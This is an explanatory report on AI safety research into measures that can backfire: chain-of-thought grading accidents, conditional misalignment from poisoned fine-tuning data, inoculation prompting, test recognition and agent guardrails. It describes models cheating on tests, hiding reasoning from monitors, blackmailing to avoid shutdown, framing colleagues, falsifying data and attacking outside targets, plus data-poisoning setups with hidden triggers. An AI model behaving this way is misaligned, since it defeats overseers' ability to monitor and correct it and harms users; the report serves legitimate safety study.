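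Anthropic doesn't know whether the 8% error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but two of its tests are relevant. In one, the model did just as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not relying on information hidden in the exact wording. In the other, the model had to complete a side task without revealing it. It succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic describes this as a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes.

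Neither test compares Mythos Preview with a version trained without the error. Mythos Preview is also far more capable than its predecessors, which alone could explain the increase. The practical damage was probably limited, because Anthropic did not rely much on reading the reasoning when it judged the model's risk. Anthropic considers this method unreliable as a general way to detect attempts to do harm.

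Redwood Research thinks someone could have noticed the error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100). The same check would miss the smaller Opus 4.6 error 99 times out of 100. For errors that small, a developer could run an automatic test that alters only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to set up.

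### OpenAI's accidental grading

In the same article, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built an automated system to detect graded reasoning, scanned its past training runs, and found some in which the grader, itself a language model, could read the reasoning of the model it was scoring. The error reached GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but OpenAI found no sign of it in GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

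OpenAI looked for damage in several ways. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found that the two kinds disagreed no more than two graders with slightly different instructions did. It also checked its monitorability score over the affected stages of training and found little change. It reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking's. Finally, it ran experiments in which it rewarded particular features of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident, to see how much training it takes to change them. In all but one experiment, it graded more samples than it had accidentally graded for any released model, and none of the experiments changed the features substantially.

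The company found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read these models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy against grading reasoning.

### Redwood Research's review of the evidence

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI. It estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added about using these models. The tests make a large, general effect unlikely, but they could miss a small effect on one important kind of statement.

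Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected episodes, the model writes that it wants power its developers wouldn't give it, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. The model could learn to leave such statements out while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The monitorability score wouldn't change, because it doesn't depend on those statements. The comparison between graders would probably not show the effect either. If graders with slightly different instructions disagree 3% of the time, a change in even 1% of scores could easily go unnoticed.

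For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this scenario involves 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Leading developers now use so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it may exceed the total in most published experiments. Redwood Research guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If the grader's scores shifted in 1% of affected episodes, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have carried some pressure to change the reasoning. OpenAI treats the real number as a commercial secret, so outsiders can't do the calculation properly.

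OpenAI's experiments partly address this objection, since most of them involved more graded samples than the accident did. But they tested features such as confidence, and rare remarks about a model's goals might be easier to train away. Redwood Research would like to see experiments on such remarks. It also wants OpenAI to publish how much the reward changed on average when the grader could see the reasoning, as a share of the reward's normal variation.

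Redwood Research tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the accident suppressed concerning statements of this kind. Even if it did, a monitor would probably still notice most attempts to do harm, because the model would need to reason about them. But the developer would lose an early warning that the model had bad goals. Later models might also learn to leave out such statements if OpenAI trained them on this model's outputs.

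How convincing OpenAI's case is depends on how much one trusts the company. Redwood Research finds the case reasonable if the information OpenAI withheld supports the company's conclusion, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI chose what to publish in order to persuade. The rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant is the most useful evidence because it comes closest to showing what would have happened without the accident. The lack of a similar rerun for GPT-5.4 Thinking is a serious gap, because that model's written reasoning matters most.

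### When the two rewards conflict

In earlier experiments on graded reasoning, models sometimes learned to write misleading text, but in other cases their reasoning stayed clear despite heavy training. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a framework for predicting the outcome before training begins.

They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the text of the reasoning. The output reward shapes the work the model does to reach an answer, while the text reward shapes the words it writes along the way. The researchers assume that a model starts out writing down the important steps of a hard problem, because current models have a strong tendency to do so. What happens next depends on whether the same text can satisfy both rewards:

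| The two rewards | Example of a reward for the text | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Penalise any mention of cheating, where only cheating passes the tests | Worse |
| Independent | Reward writing in capital letters | None |
| Aligned | Reward logically sound steps | Better, or at least no worse |

In the first case, the model would lose points for describing its work accurately, so it can score well on both counts only if its text stops matching what it does. In the second, the model can still write down a plan to cheat in capital letters. In the third, writing sound steps helps the model find the right answer, so it has a reason to follow the reasoning it writes.

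The researchers tested the framework in two environments. In one, a model had to track a series of coin flips and give the final state, while a monitor looked for reasoning about the coins. One of the conflicting rewards penalised length, which led the model to use abbreviations that no longer clearly showed what it was tracking. The other was a coding task that involved inserting a backdoor, a hidden weakness in a program, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In both environments, monitoring failed under conflicting rewards but still worked well under independent or aligned ones.

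Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to satisfy. This may explain the inconsistent earlier results, because some experiments might have stopped before the pressure overcame the model's habit of writing down its reasoning. For the same reason, a short experiment in which nothing went wrong should not be too reassuring.

Two artificial environments are a small basis for a general rule, and the framework is harder to apply to real training because developers have to know what a task actually rewards, including any loopholes they have overlooked. The same penalty can also fall into different classes on different tasks. If honest work can pass the tests, a model can avoid the penalty by working honestly, as intended, but if honest work can't pass, the penalty conflicts with the output reward. That conflict would probably have arisen if OpenAI had penalised talk of cheating on the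 ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

The coin-flip result also shows that a reward on the reasoning text can make the text harder to monitor even when the reward has nothing to do with safety. A length penalty can have this effect, and developers have ordinary reasons to use one, since long reasoning takes time and costs money.

Neither company has published enough to classify its accidents. A grader that ignored the reasoning would have done no harm, while one that marked down visible cheating could have done harm only on tasks where cheating earned a higher reward.

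### Training that makes reasoning more informative

Reinforcement learning sometimes makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, the monitorability score rose in the early steps and then changed little, even though OpenAI rewarded results and not reasoning.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied this in two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights. They trained versions of each on different kinds of tasks, rewarding only correct answers and the right format, and measured the score OpenAI uses. The table shows the average gains on a scale from 0 to 1. The later figures are relative to the highest score in the first 300 steps.

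| Training tasks | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and it depended heavily on the training tasks. Training the larger model on science made its reasoning less informative on tests of coding and deliberate underperformance. Adding a final stage of instruction-following tasks after more general training raised the larger model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57. Those versions also trained for longer in total, so the type of task may not explain the whole gain.

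Models that improved at a task didn't reliably produce more informative reasoning. Xiong and colleagues link the gains to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the reasoning. A higher score may therefore mean that a monitor can better predict the model's behaviour, even though the written steps are no more accurate about how the model reached its answer.

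A more direct approach is to reward reasoning for being informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Its reasoning carries one bit of information about the answer if a reader can use it to predict the answer with certainty, and zero bits if the reader can still do no better than chance.

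Bakker and Anwar tested this reward on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of compressed reasoning, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three. The reward also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

This reward grades the reasoning, but it needs no monitor or list of bad thoughts, so a model gains nothing from making its text look innocent. A rule against all grading of reasoning is therefore too broad. The reward is still limited, because reasoning can accurately predict a harmful answer without explaining why the model chose it.

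Avoiding accidental grading also won't be enough to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models and some changes in architecture let models do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect warning signs, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

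Accidental grading is only one possible explanation when a new model's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. Redwood Research suspects that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but doesn't think accidental grading is the main cause. It guesses that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answering, so training that improves the answers also changes how the reasoning reads.

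### When this safeguard reverses

Grading the reasoning is most likely to cause a reversal when misbehaviour earns a higher reward than honest work, training continues long enough to change the written reasoning, and the developer depends on a monitor to catch the remaining misbehaviour. The experiments with conflicting rewards show convincingly that this kind of training can ruin a monitor. Nobody has measured whether such training has led to more harm from deployed models, so a reversal outside the laboratory is plausible but not shown. The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI don't settle the question, because neither company found clear damage and neither was grading the reasoning as a safety measure.

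A reversal is unlikely if honest work scores as well as cheating, or if the reward is higher for reasoning that matches what the model does. It is also unlikely if the developer has another reliable way to catch the misbehaviour, such as checking the finished work, because losing the monitor would do little harm.

Developers can act on what a monitor finds without grading the model's written reasoning. Anthropic says that when its monitors reveal cheating during training, it looks for the cause, such as a faulty reward or a loophole in the task, and fixes that. It doesn't train directly against the monitors it uses to detect misbehaviour. Fixing the cause removes the reward for cheating without penalising the model for writing about it.

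Closing the loopholes that a model mentions in its reasoning still puts some indirect pressure on that reasoning. If a developer closes only those loopholes, training continues to reward the model for exploiting others without mentioning them. The monitor then detects less and less cheating even though some continues, much as retraining can suppress bad behaviour only in tests. A developer can look for undetected cheating by having people examine a random sample of high-scoring work, including work that the monitor has cleared.

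## Retraining that removes misbehaviour only where tests look

Developers who find a model misbehaving in a test usually retrain the model and run the test again. If the model passes, it may now behave well everywhere, or only in situations like those in the test. Several common retraining methods can produce a model that behaves well mainly in the situations that developers test.

### How a narrow fault spreads

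In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. This effect, called emergent misalignment, also occurs in some helpful-only models. One interpretation is that training on the flawed code changes the character the model plays. An assistant that secretly sabotages its users' code is probably malicious, and a malicious assistant would give bad medical advice too.

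Bad examples can get into training by accident, for instance when a model earns a high score by cheating. Developers have three usual ways to limit the damage:

- They mix the bad examples with good ones.
- They train the model on good examples afterwards.
- They use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples that permits or requests the bad behaviour. This gives the behaviour an innocent explanation, so the model should act normally once the instruction is gone.

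Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested all three in *Conditional misalignment*. After each repair, models looked much better on ordinary questions. But when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the bad training data, the misbehaviour returned, again broader and worse than anything in that data. They call this conditional misalignment.

### Poisonous fish and flawed code

To test mixing, the researchers generated recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves in baked cod, and every other dish was safe. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets in which 10, 20 or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Then they asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, in an ordinary version and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

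When 20% of the recipes in its training data were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no bad answers to the ordinary questions. But it gave bad answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. Neither question is about cooking, so the model had learned to misbehave beyond giving poisonous fish recipes. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test, so that test did not detect the problem either. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave some bad answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

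A second experiment mixed the flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations. Here the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a piece of Python code, which is harmless in itself. The table gives the share of bad answers:

| Model | Ordinary questions, any mix up to 90% flawed code | Coding-style prompt, 20% flawed code | Coding-style prompt, 90% flawed code |
|---|---|---|---|
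| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A model's answers to the ordinary questions gave almost no indication of how much bad data it had been trained on. A developer who cut the flawed code from 90% to 20% of the training data would have seen hardly any change in those answers, and GPT-4o would have improved by less than three percentage points under the coding-style prompt.

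The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model with public weights. It also appeared when Dubiński and colleagues replaced the flawed code with bad security advice. The cue in that case was a request to explain the answer as if to a beginner, an ordinary request that many users would make.

### Good examples afterwards

For the second repair, the researchers retrained models that had been trained entirely on flawed code, using up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions. With the coding-style prompt, it gave bad answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it, and mainly to two of the eight questions.

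The later training probably removed nearly all of the cued misbehaviour as well, since GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 90% flawed code gave bad answers 25% of the time under the same prompt. But the remaining 0.41% could still mean many bad answers from a model with millions of users, and the ordinary test would not have revealed them.

In 2025, Anthropic found a larger gap in models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and had become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues recount that safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents. This is more worrying than the fish recipes because the cue was agentic work, a very common way of using the model.

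### Inoculation prompting

Anthropic's study also reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and the company began using it to train Claude. Anthropic ran its tests without the inoculation instruction, as customers would normally use the model. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculated models with the instruction restored and with similar instructions.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the flawed code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, the model behaved well when given no instruction, but it gave a substantial share of bad answers when told to be truth-seeking, and especially when told not to worry about offending people. Those last two instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

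Another experiment used 90 harmless-looking answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. The researchers inoculated against the persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models their name, using the same format:

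| Instruction during the test | Called itself Hitler, no inoculation | Called itself Hitler, after inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | Almost never |
| The inoculation instruction | 0% | Nearly 100% |

The inoculated column leaves out one of the ten models, in which the method failed. On this narrow measure, inoculation made the cued behaviour far worse. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in some models. With a different inoculation text, only close paraphrases of that text revived the persona. The effect on general misbehaviour was much smaller. Without an instruction, inoculation cut bad answers from 11% to 6%, and restoring the inoculation text raised them to 13%.

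These experiments differ from how companies train their models. Most used answers that the model had not written and that included no reasoning, and both choices seem to make the problem worse. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave bad answers 21.6% of the time when given the inoculation text after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples cut this rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Inoculation in real training may therefore leave less misbehaviour behind than the Hitler experiment suggests, though none of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

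### When a repair becomes a reversal

Dubiński and colleagues stress that the repairs also tend to reduce misbehaviour when the cue is present. Skipping them would usually mean releasing a worse model. But the researchers warn that a developer could mistake a clean test result for proof that the problem has gone. Whether this false assurance becomes a reversal depends on what the developer would have done without the repair.

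Suppose a model will have 10,000 conversations, of which 500 contain a cue. Without a repair, it gives bad answers in 20% of ordinary conversations and 60% of cued ones. The repair cuts these to 0% and 20%. The developer tests only ordinary questions. With these invented figures, the results are:

| | Bad answers in the test | Bad answers after release |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 20% | 1,900 + 300 = 2,200 |
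| Repair | 0% | 0 + 100 = 100 |

If the developer would release the model either way, the repair prevents 2,100 bad answers. But if it releases only models that pass the test, it would have held back the unrepaired model, which would then have given no bad answers. The repaired model passes and gives 100. If the developer also decides to sell it as a coding assistant because of the clean result, and 8,000 of the conversations then contain the cue, the model gives 1,600 bad answers.

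The comparison with zero is a little unfair, since a developer that holds back one model will usually offer another. If customers would otherwise have used an older model that gave 150 bad answers, releasing the repaired one for ordinary use is still an improvement. A reversal of this kind is plausible, but nobody has documented one in a real release. A developer can reduce the risk by including cues from the training data in its tests. This is easy when the developer knows which examples were bad, but much harder when bad examples entered the data unnoticed.

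### Inoculating a model in advance

Inoculation prompting works only if the developer controls the instructions during training and knows which behaviour to inoculate against. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether a developer could instead change a model's beliefs beforehand, so that learning to cheat would do less damage. They also checked whether ordinary inoculation worked outside Anthropic.

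They gave Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. Reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, and it also became more misaligned in other situations. They tested, for example, whether it would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a crime. Adding an instruction that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation, prevented most of the misalignment. The inoculated models still cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. An earlier replication by AISI researchers found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested, so the method may not work equally well everywhere.

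To change the model's beliefs, Jose and Stastny trained another copy on about 56,000 invented documents, including magazine articles, in which cheating helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model then spoke well of cheating, defended that view in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than the model given no protection. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

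The documents had also raised misalignment before the model learned to cheat, mainly because of the blackmail test, where its score jumped from about 0 to about 0.9. Critics have called that kind of scenario unrealistic, so Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison without it:

| | Before learning to cheat | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

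Most of the early difference disappears, but the model with documents still gets much worse once it learns to cheat, which is a measured reversal within this experiment.

They suspect that models already associate cheating with bad character because of the enormous amount of text used in their initial training, and that the documents meant to break this link strengthened it. In a further experiment, which fits this idea, the documents connected cheating with an unrelated habit of judging actions by their consequences, and the model took up that habit after learning to cheat. So documents could create a new association, even though they had failed to remove an existing one. The evidence comes from one model and one set of problems, and a much larger set of documents might have worked.

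The experiment also shows a risk in checking a fix by asking the model for its views. When asked about cheating, the model gave exactly the answers its trainers wanted, but those answers were a poor predictor of how further training would affect it.

### Clean data that strengthens bad data

In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues described earlier, clean examples made inoculated cheating examples more harmful, which seems to contradict the idea that mixing in good data helps. The results probably differ because Dubiński's flawed code did a lot of damage by itself, so the good data had plenty to correct, whereas the inoculated cheating examples did almost no damage.

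Another version of the experiment shows the effect more clearly. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists produced for other users without the German instruction, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training for just as long on only the original 5,000 lists had no effect, so the extra training alone wasn't the cause.

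Number lists can transfer a habit in this way only between copies of the same model, but the effect of clean data doesn't depend on such transfer. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to name birds for Michael using obsolete 19th-century names. Adding modern bird names for other users raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%. The model again used this style mainly for Michael.

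Clarke and colleagues explain the results with a simple statistical model. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger (here, the name Michael) is present is

share = 1 ÷ [1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)]

where p is the number of bad examples and n the number of clean ones. The similarity between the two kinds of task is q, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. A name is a small part of a prompt, so c is much larger than a. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 bad examples, the formula gives:

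| Clean examples | Similarity | Share of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% |

As in the cheating experiment, clean examples of the same task provide the contrast that ties the trait to the trigger, and unrelated data can't. The formula is only a rough guide, since it can't explain, for example, why a different model learned the German habit from 50,000 bad lists and no clean ones.

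In the cheating experiment, clean answers to the same kind of task led to 15.7% bad answers under the inoculation text, compared with 9.7% for general instructions and 6.0% for mathematics problems. This is a problem for developers, because they would naturally choose good examples of the same task to counteract bad ones. Developers who use inoculation prompting may also create this contrast between clean and cheating examples by accident, if they attach the instruction only to the cheating examples.

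Checking each batch of data separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because the bad examples looked almost harmless until the researchers combined them with the clean ones. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a batch's source, such as unusual templates, but they haven't tested this.

### Training on situations like the test

A developer can also teach a model directly how to behave in the situations where it failed. Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant behaved well. They measured how often it misbehaved in three test scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

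| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant explaining its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas eventually removed almost all misbehaviour in these scenarios, but it did not reduce it in a separate, broader set of automated tests. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. If Anthropic had relied on the three scenarios alone, it would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

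The model in the last row of the table was trained on only a twenty-eighth as much data as the one in the row above, and it did best on the broader tests. In its training data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the examples look quite different from the scenarios. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written description of its character.

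Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models it trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic also changed other parts of the models' training, so this comparison can't show how much the test-like data mattered. There is no evidence that this data made Sonnet 4.5 worse. The data seems to have improved the model's behaviour somewhat in a narrow range of situations, while making one test much less informative.

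Invented documents worked better here than in Jose and Stastny's experiment. In one experiment, documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They may have worked better because they described good behaviour as good, whereas Jose and Stastny used theirs to encourage approval of something the model already associated with bad behaviour.

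### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is in one. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception, encountered this in a 2025 study of scheming, which is when a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a set of principles against covert action and trained them to reason about these before acting. In tests that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

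After the training, the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. In further experiments, o3 and o4-mini took fewer covert actions when they reasoned as if they were being tested, and more when they didn't. OpenAI and Apollo therefore couldn't rule out that recognising the tests explained part of the improvement.

More recent models recognise tests often enough to make some results hard to interpret. In simulated coding tasks based on employees' real work, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed that it recognised the test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's September 2026 system card for Astra. In Apollo's tests of a near-final version of Astra, the figure was 41.1% at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. The older GPT-5.5 reached 27.7% at high effort.

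Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested and the testing lasted only three days. That is reasonable for the tests as a whole, but some of the improvements are too large to be explained by the recognition that Astra put into words. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Astra were as dishonest as Sol and behaved well only when it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise about 99.5% of the runs as tests (1 − 0.0017 ÷ 0.36). It put such recognition into words in at most about half of Apollo's samples.

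However, Astra may recognise tests without saying so in its chain of thought, which OpenAI found to be less revealing than Sol's. On the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra's more serious misbehaviour was 53% rarer than Sol's overall, and about 57% rarer where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. This suggests that the improvement is at least partly real, though the same doubt applies. OpenAI also built several of its other tests after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have trained on them.

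Recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises that appeared to have internet access. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and still did so in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. It often considered, rightly, that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they aren't real, the 60 attacks exaggerate the danger. But models from other developers have attacked real targets after wrongly describing real surroundings as simulated, so outsiders get little protection if a model attacks only when it believes it is in a test.

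## Safety warnings and guardrails given to running agents

Developers can also check an agent's actions while it works, which may catch misbehaviour that testing and retraining missed. Before the agent takes a step, such as sending an email or making a payment, a guardrail between the agent and its tools examines the proposed step and either lets it through or sends a message back.

Some guardrails check each step an agent proposes against fixed rules. A predictive guardrail instead uses a language model to forecast the step's consequences, including delayed harm. If an agent is about to publish a report that still contains people's names, the guardrail might give the step a high risk score, cite the relevant privacy rule and advise removing the names. In an advisory system, the agent can ignore the warning. In a blocking system, the guardrail stops any step that scores above a threshold,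 and the agent has to propose another, which the guardrail also checks. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, allows two revisions before it ends the task. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guardrail that alerts a person when the agent runs out of attempts.

### Whether predictive warnings make agents safer

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of system against a baseline without forecasts. Each of four models acted as an agent and also made the forecasts for that agent. In simulated office work, agents got a safety score from 0 to 100 for staying within their permissions, and a separate score for completing tasks. In simulated household chores, one measure was the share of tasks that an agent finished and that passed the safety checks.

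| Agent | Office safety, no forecasts | Office safety, advice | Office safety, blocking | Chores done safely, no forecasts | Chores done safely, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

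Blocking made all four agents safer in the office, but only Gemini did better at the chores. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens in the office and three times as many in the household.

Advice lowered the office safety scores of two agents, GLM and Qwen. GLM's drop of 1.9 points could easily be noise, since Qwen's score without forecasts varied by two points between comparisons. Qwen's drop is more convincing, because it lost 3.4 points with its own forecasts, 5.9 with Gemini's and 4.8 with DeepSeek's. This looks like a small reversal, though it involves one agent in one simulated environment.

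Agents in the office asked for a risk forecast in only 25 to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next step afterwards, but they corrected an unsafe step at most 20% of the time. Sometimes they treated a low risk score as permission. One agent prepared a compliance report, received a forecast of zero risk and filed the report. The benchmark then recorded a breach of an access rule.

Blocking can fail in a similar way. In one household task, the guardrail stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and told it to switch the strip off first. The simulation didn't allow the agent to switch it off, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the forecast risk was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still on. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

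The forecasts also missed many risks, especially those further ahead. Most steps are harmless, so a predictor can be right most of the time and still miss many dangerous steps.

### Replacing the warning to see what it does

A warning might help because of what it tells the agent, or simply because it interrupts the agent. To separate these explanations, Zhao and colleagues altered the messages in the blocking system:

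| Message the agent receives | Steps the guardrail blocks | What it rules out if the real warning does better |
|---|---|---|
| Empty: no explanation or advice | Those it judges risky | That blocking alone explains the benefit |
| Irrelevant: readable text about something else | Those it judges risky | That any readable message would do |
| Filler: vague text of the same length | Those it judges risky | That a longer message is enough |
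| Corrupted: key words garbled | Those it judges risky | That the agent doesn't need the details |
| Reversed: safe steps called risky, and risky ones safe | Those it judges safe | That it doesn't matter which steps the guardrail blocks |

With real warnings, Qwen scored 85.1 for safety and 82.4 for task completion. Irrelevant text raised its safety score to 88.6 but cut completion to 71.9. Reversed warnings produced Qwen's highest safety score, 90.1, but cut completion to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion with reversed warnings. An agent that completes almost no tasks has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

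The models differed in how much they used the content of the explanations. GLM, like Qwen, became safer and less productive when the explanation was empty, irrelevant or corrupted. Gemini became less safe and less productive, so the real explanations seem to have helped it.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can survive corrupted predictions. Their results support this for the text of the predictions, but the first four conditions left the underlying risk judgement unchanged, and the guardrail still used that judgement to decide what to block. The results therefore suggest that blocking accounts for much of the safety gain, but they don't show that the forecasts are worthless. The reversed condition does change the judgement, but it probably also changes how many steps the guardrail blocks. A useful extra control would block steps at random, as often as the real guardrail does.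 Repeating the controls with advice alone, where Qwen became less safe, would also help.

Accurate information can help if the model uses it. When the researchers replaced the forecast with the result of trying the step in a separate copy of the environment, Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 with no drop in task completion, but the safety scores of Qwen and GLM hardly changed.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail with fixed rules, comparing a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. The hints led agents to repeat blocked requests less often and helped four of the five models complete more tasks. But they did not make agents safer than bare refusals did. A model acting as judge found rule-breaking in 9.7% of runs without a guardrail, 5.6% with bare refusals and 6.5% with hints.

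### Instructions that raise error rates

Developers can give an agent standing safety instructions, which usually help a little. *SafePro* (2026) reports that such instructions cut unsafe behaviour by 5 to 10% in three models doing professional tasks. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that explicit warnings helped most models, but the benefit varied by type of risk.

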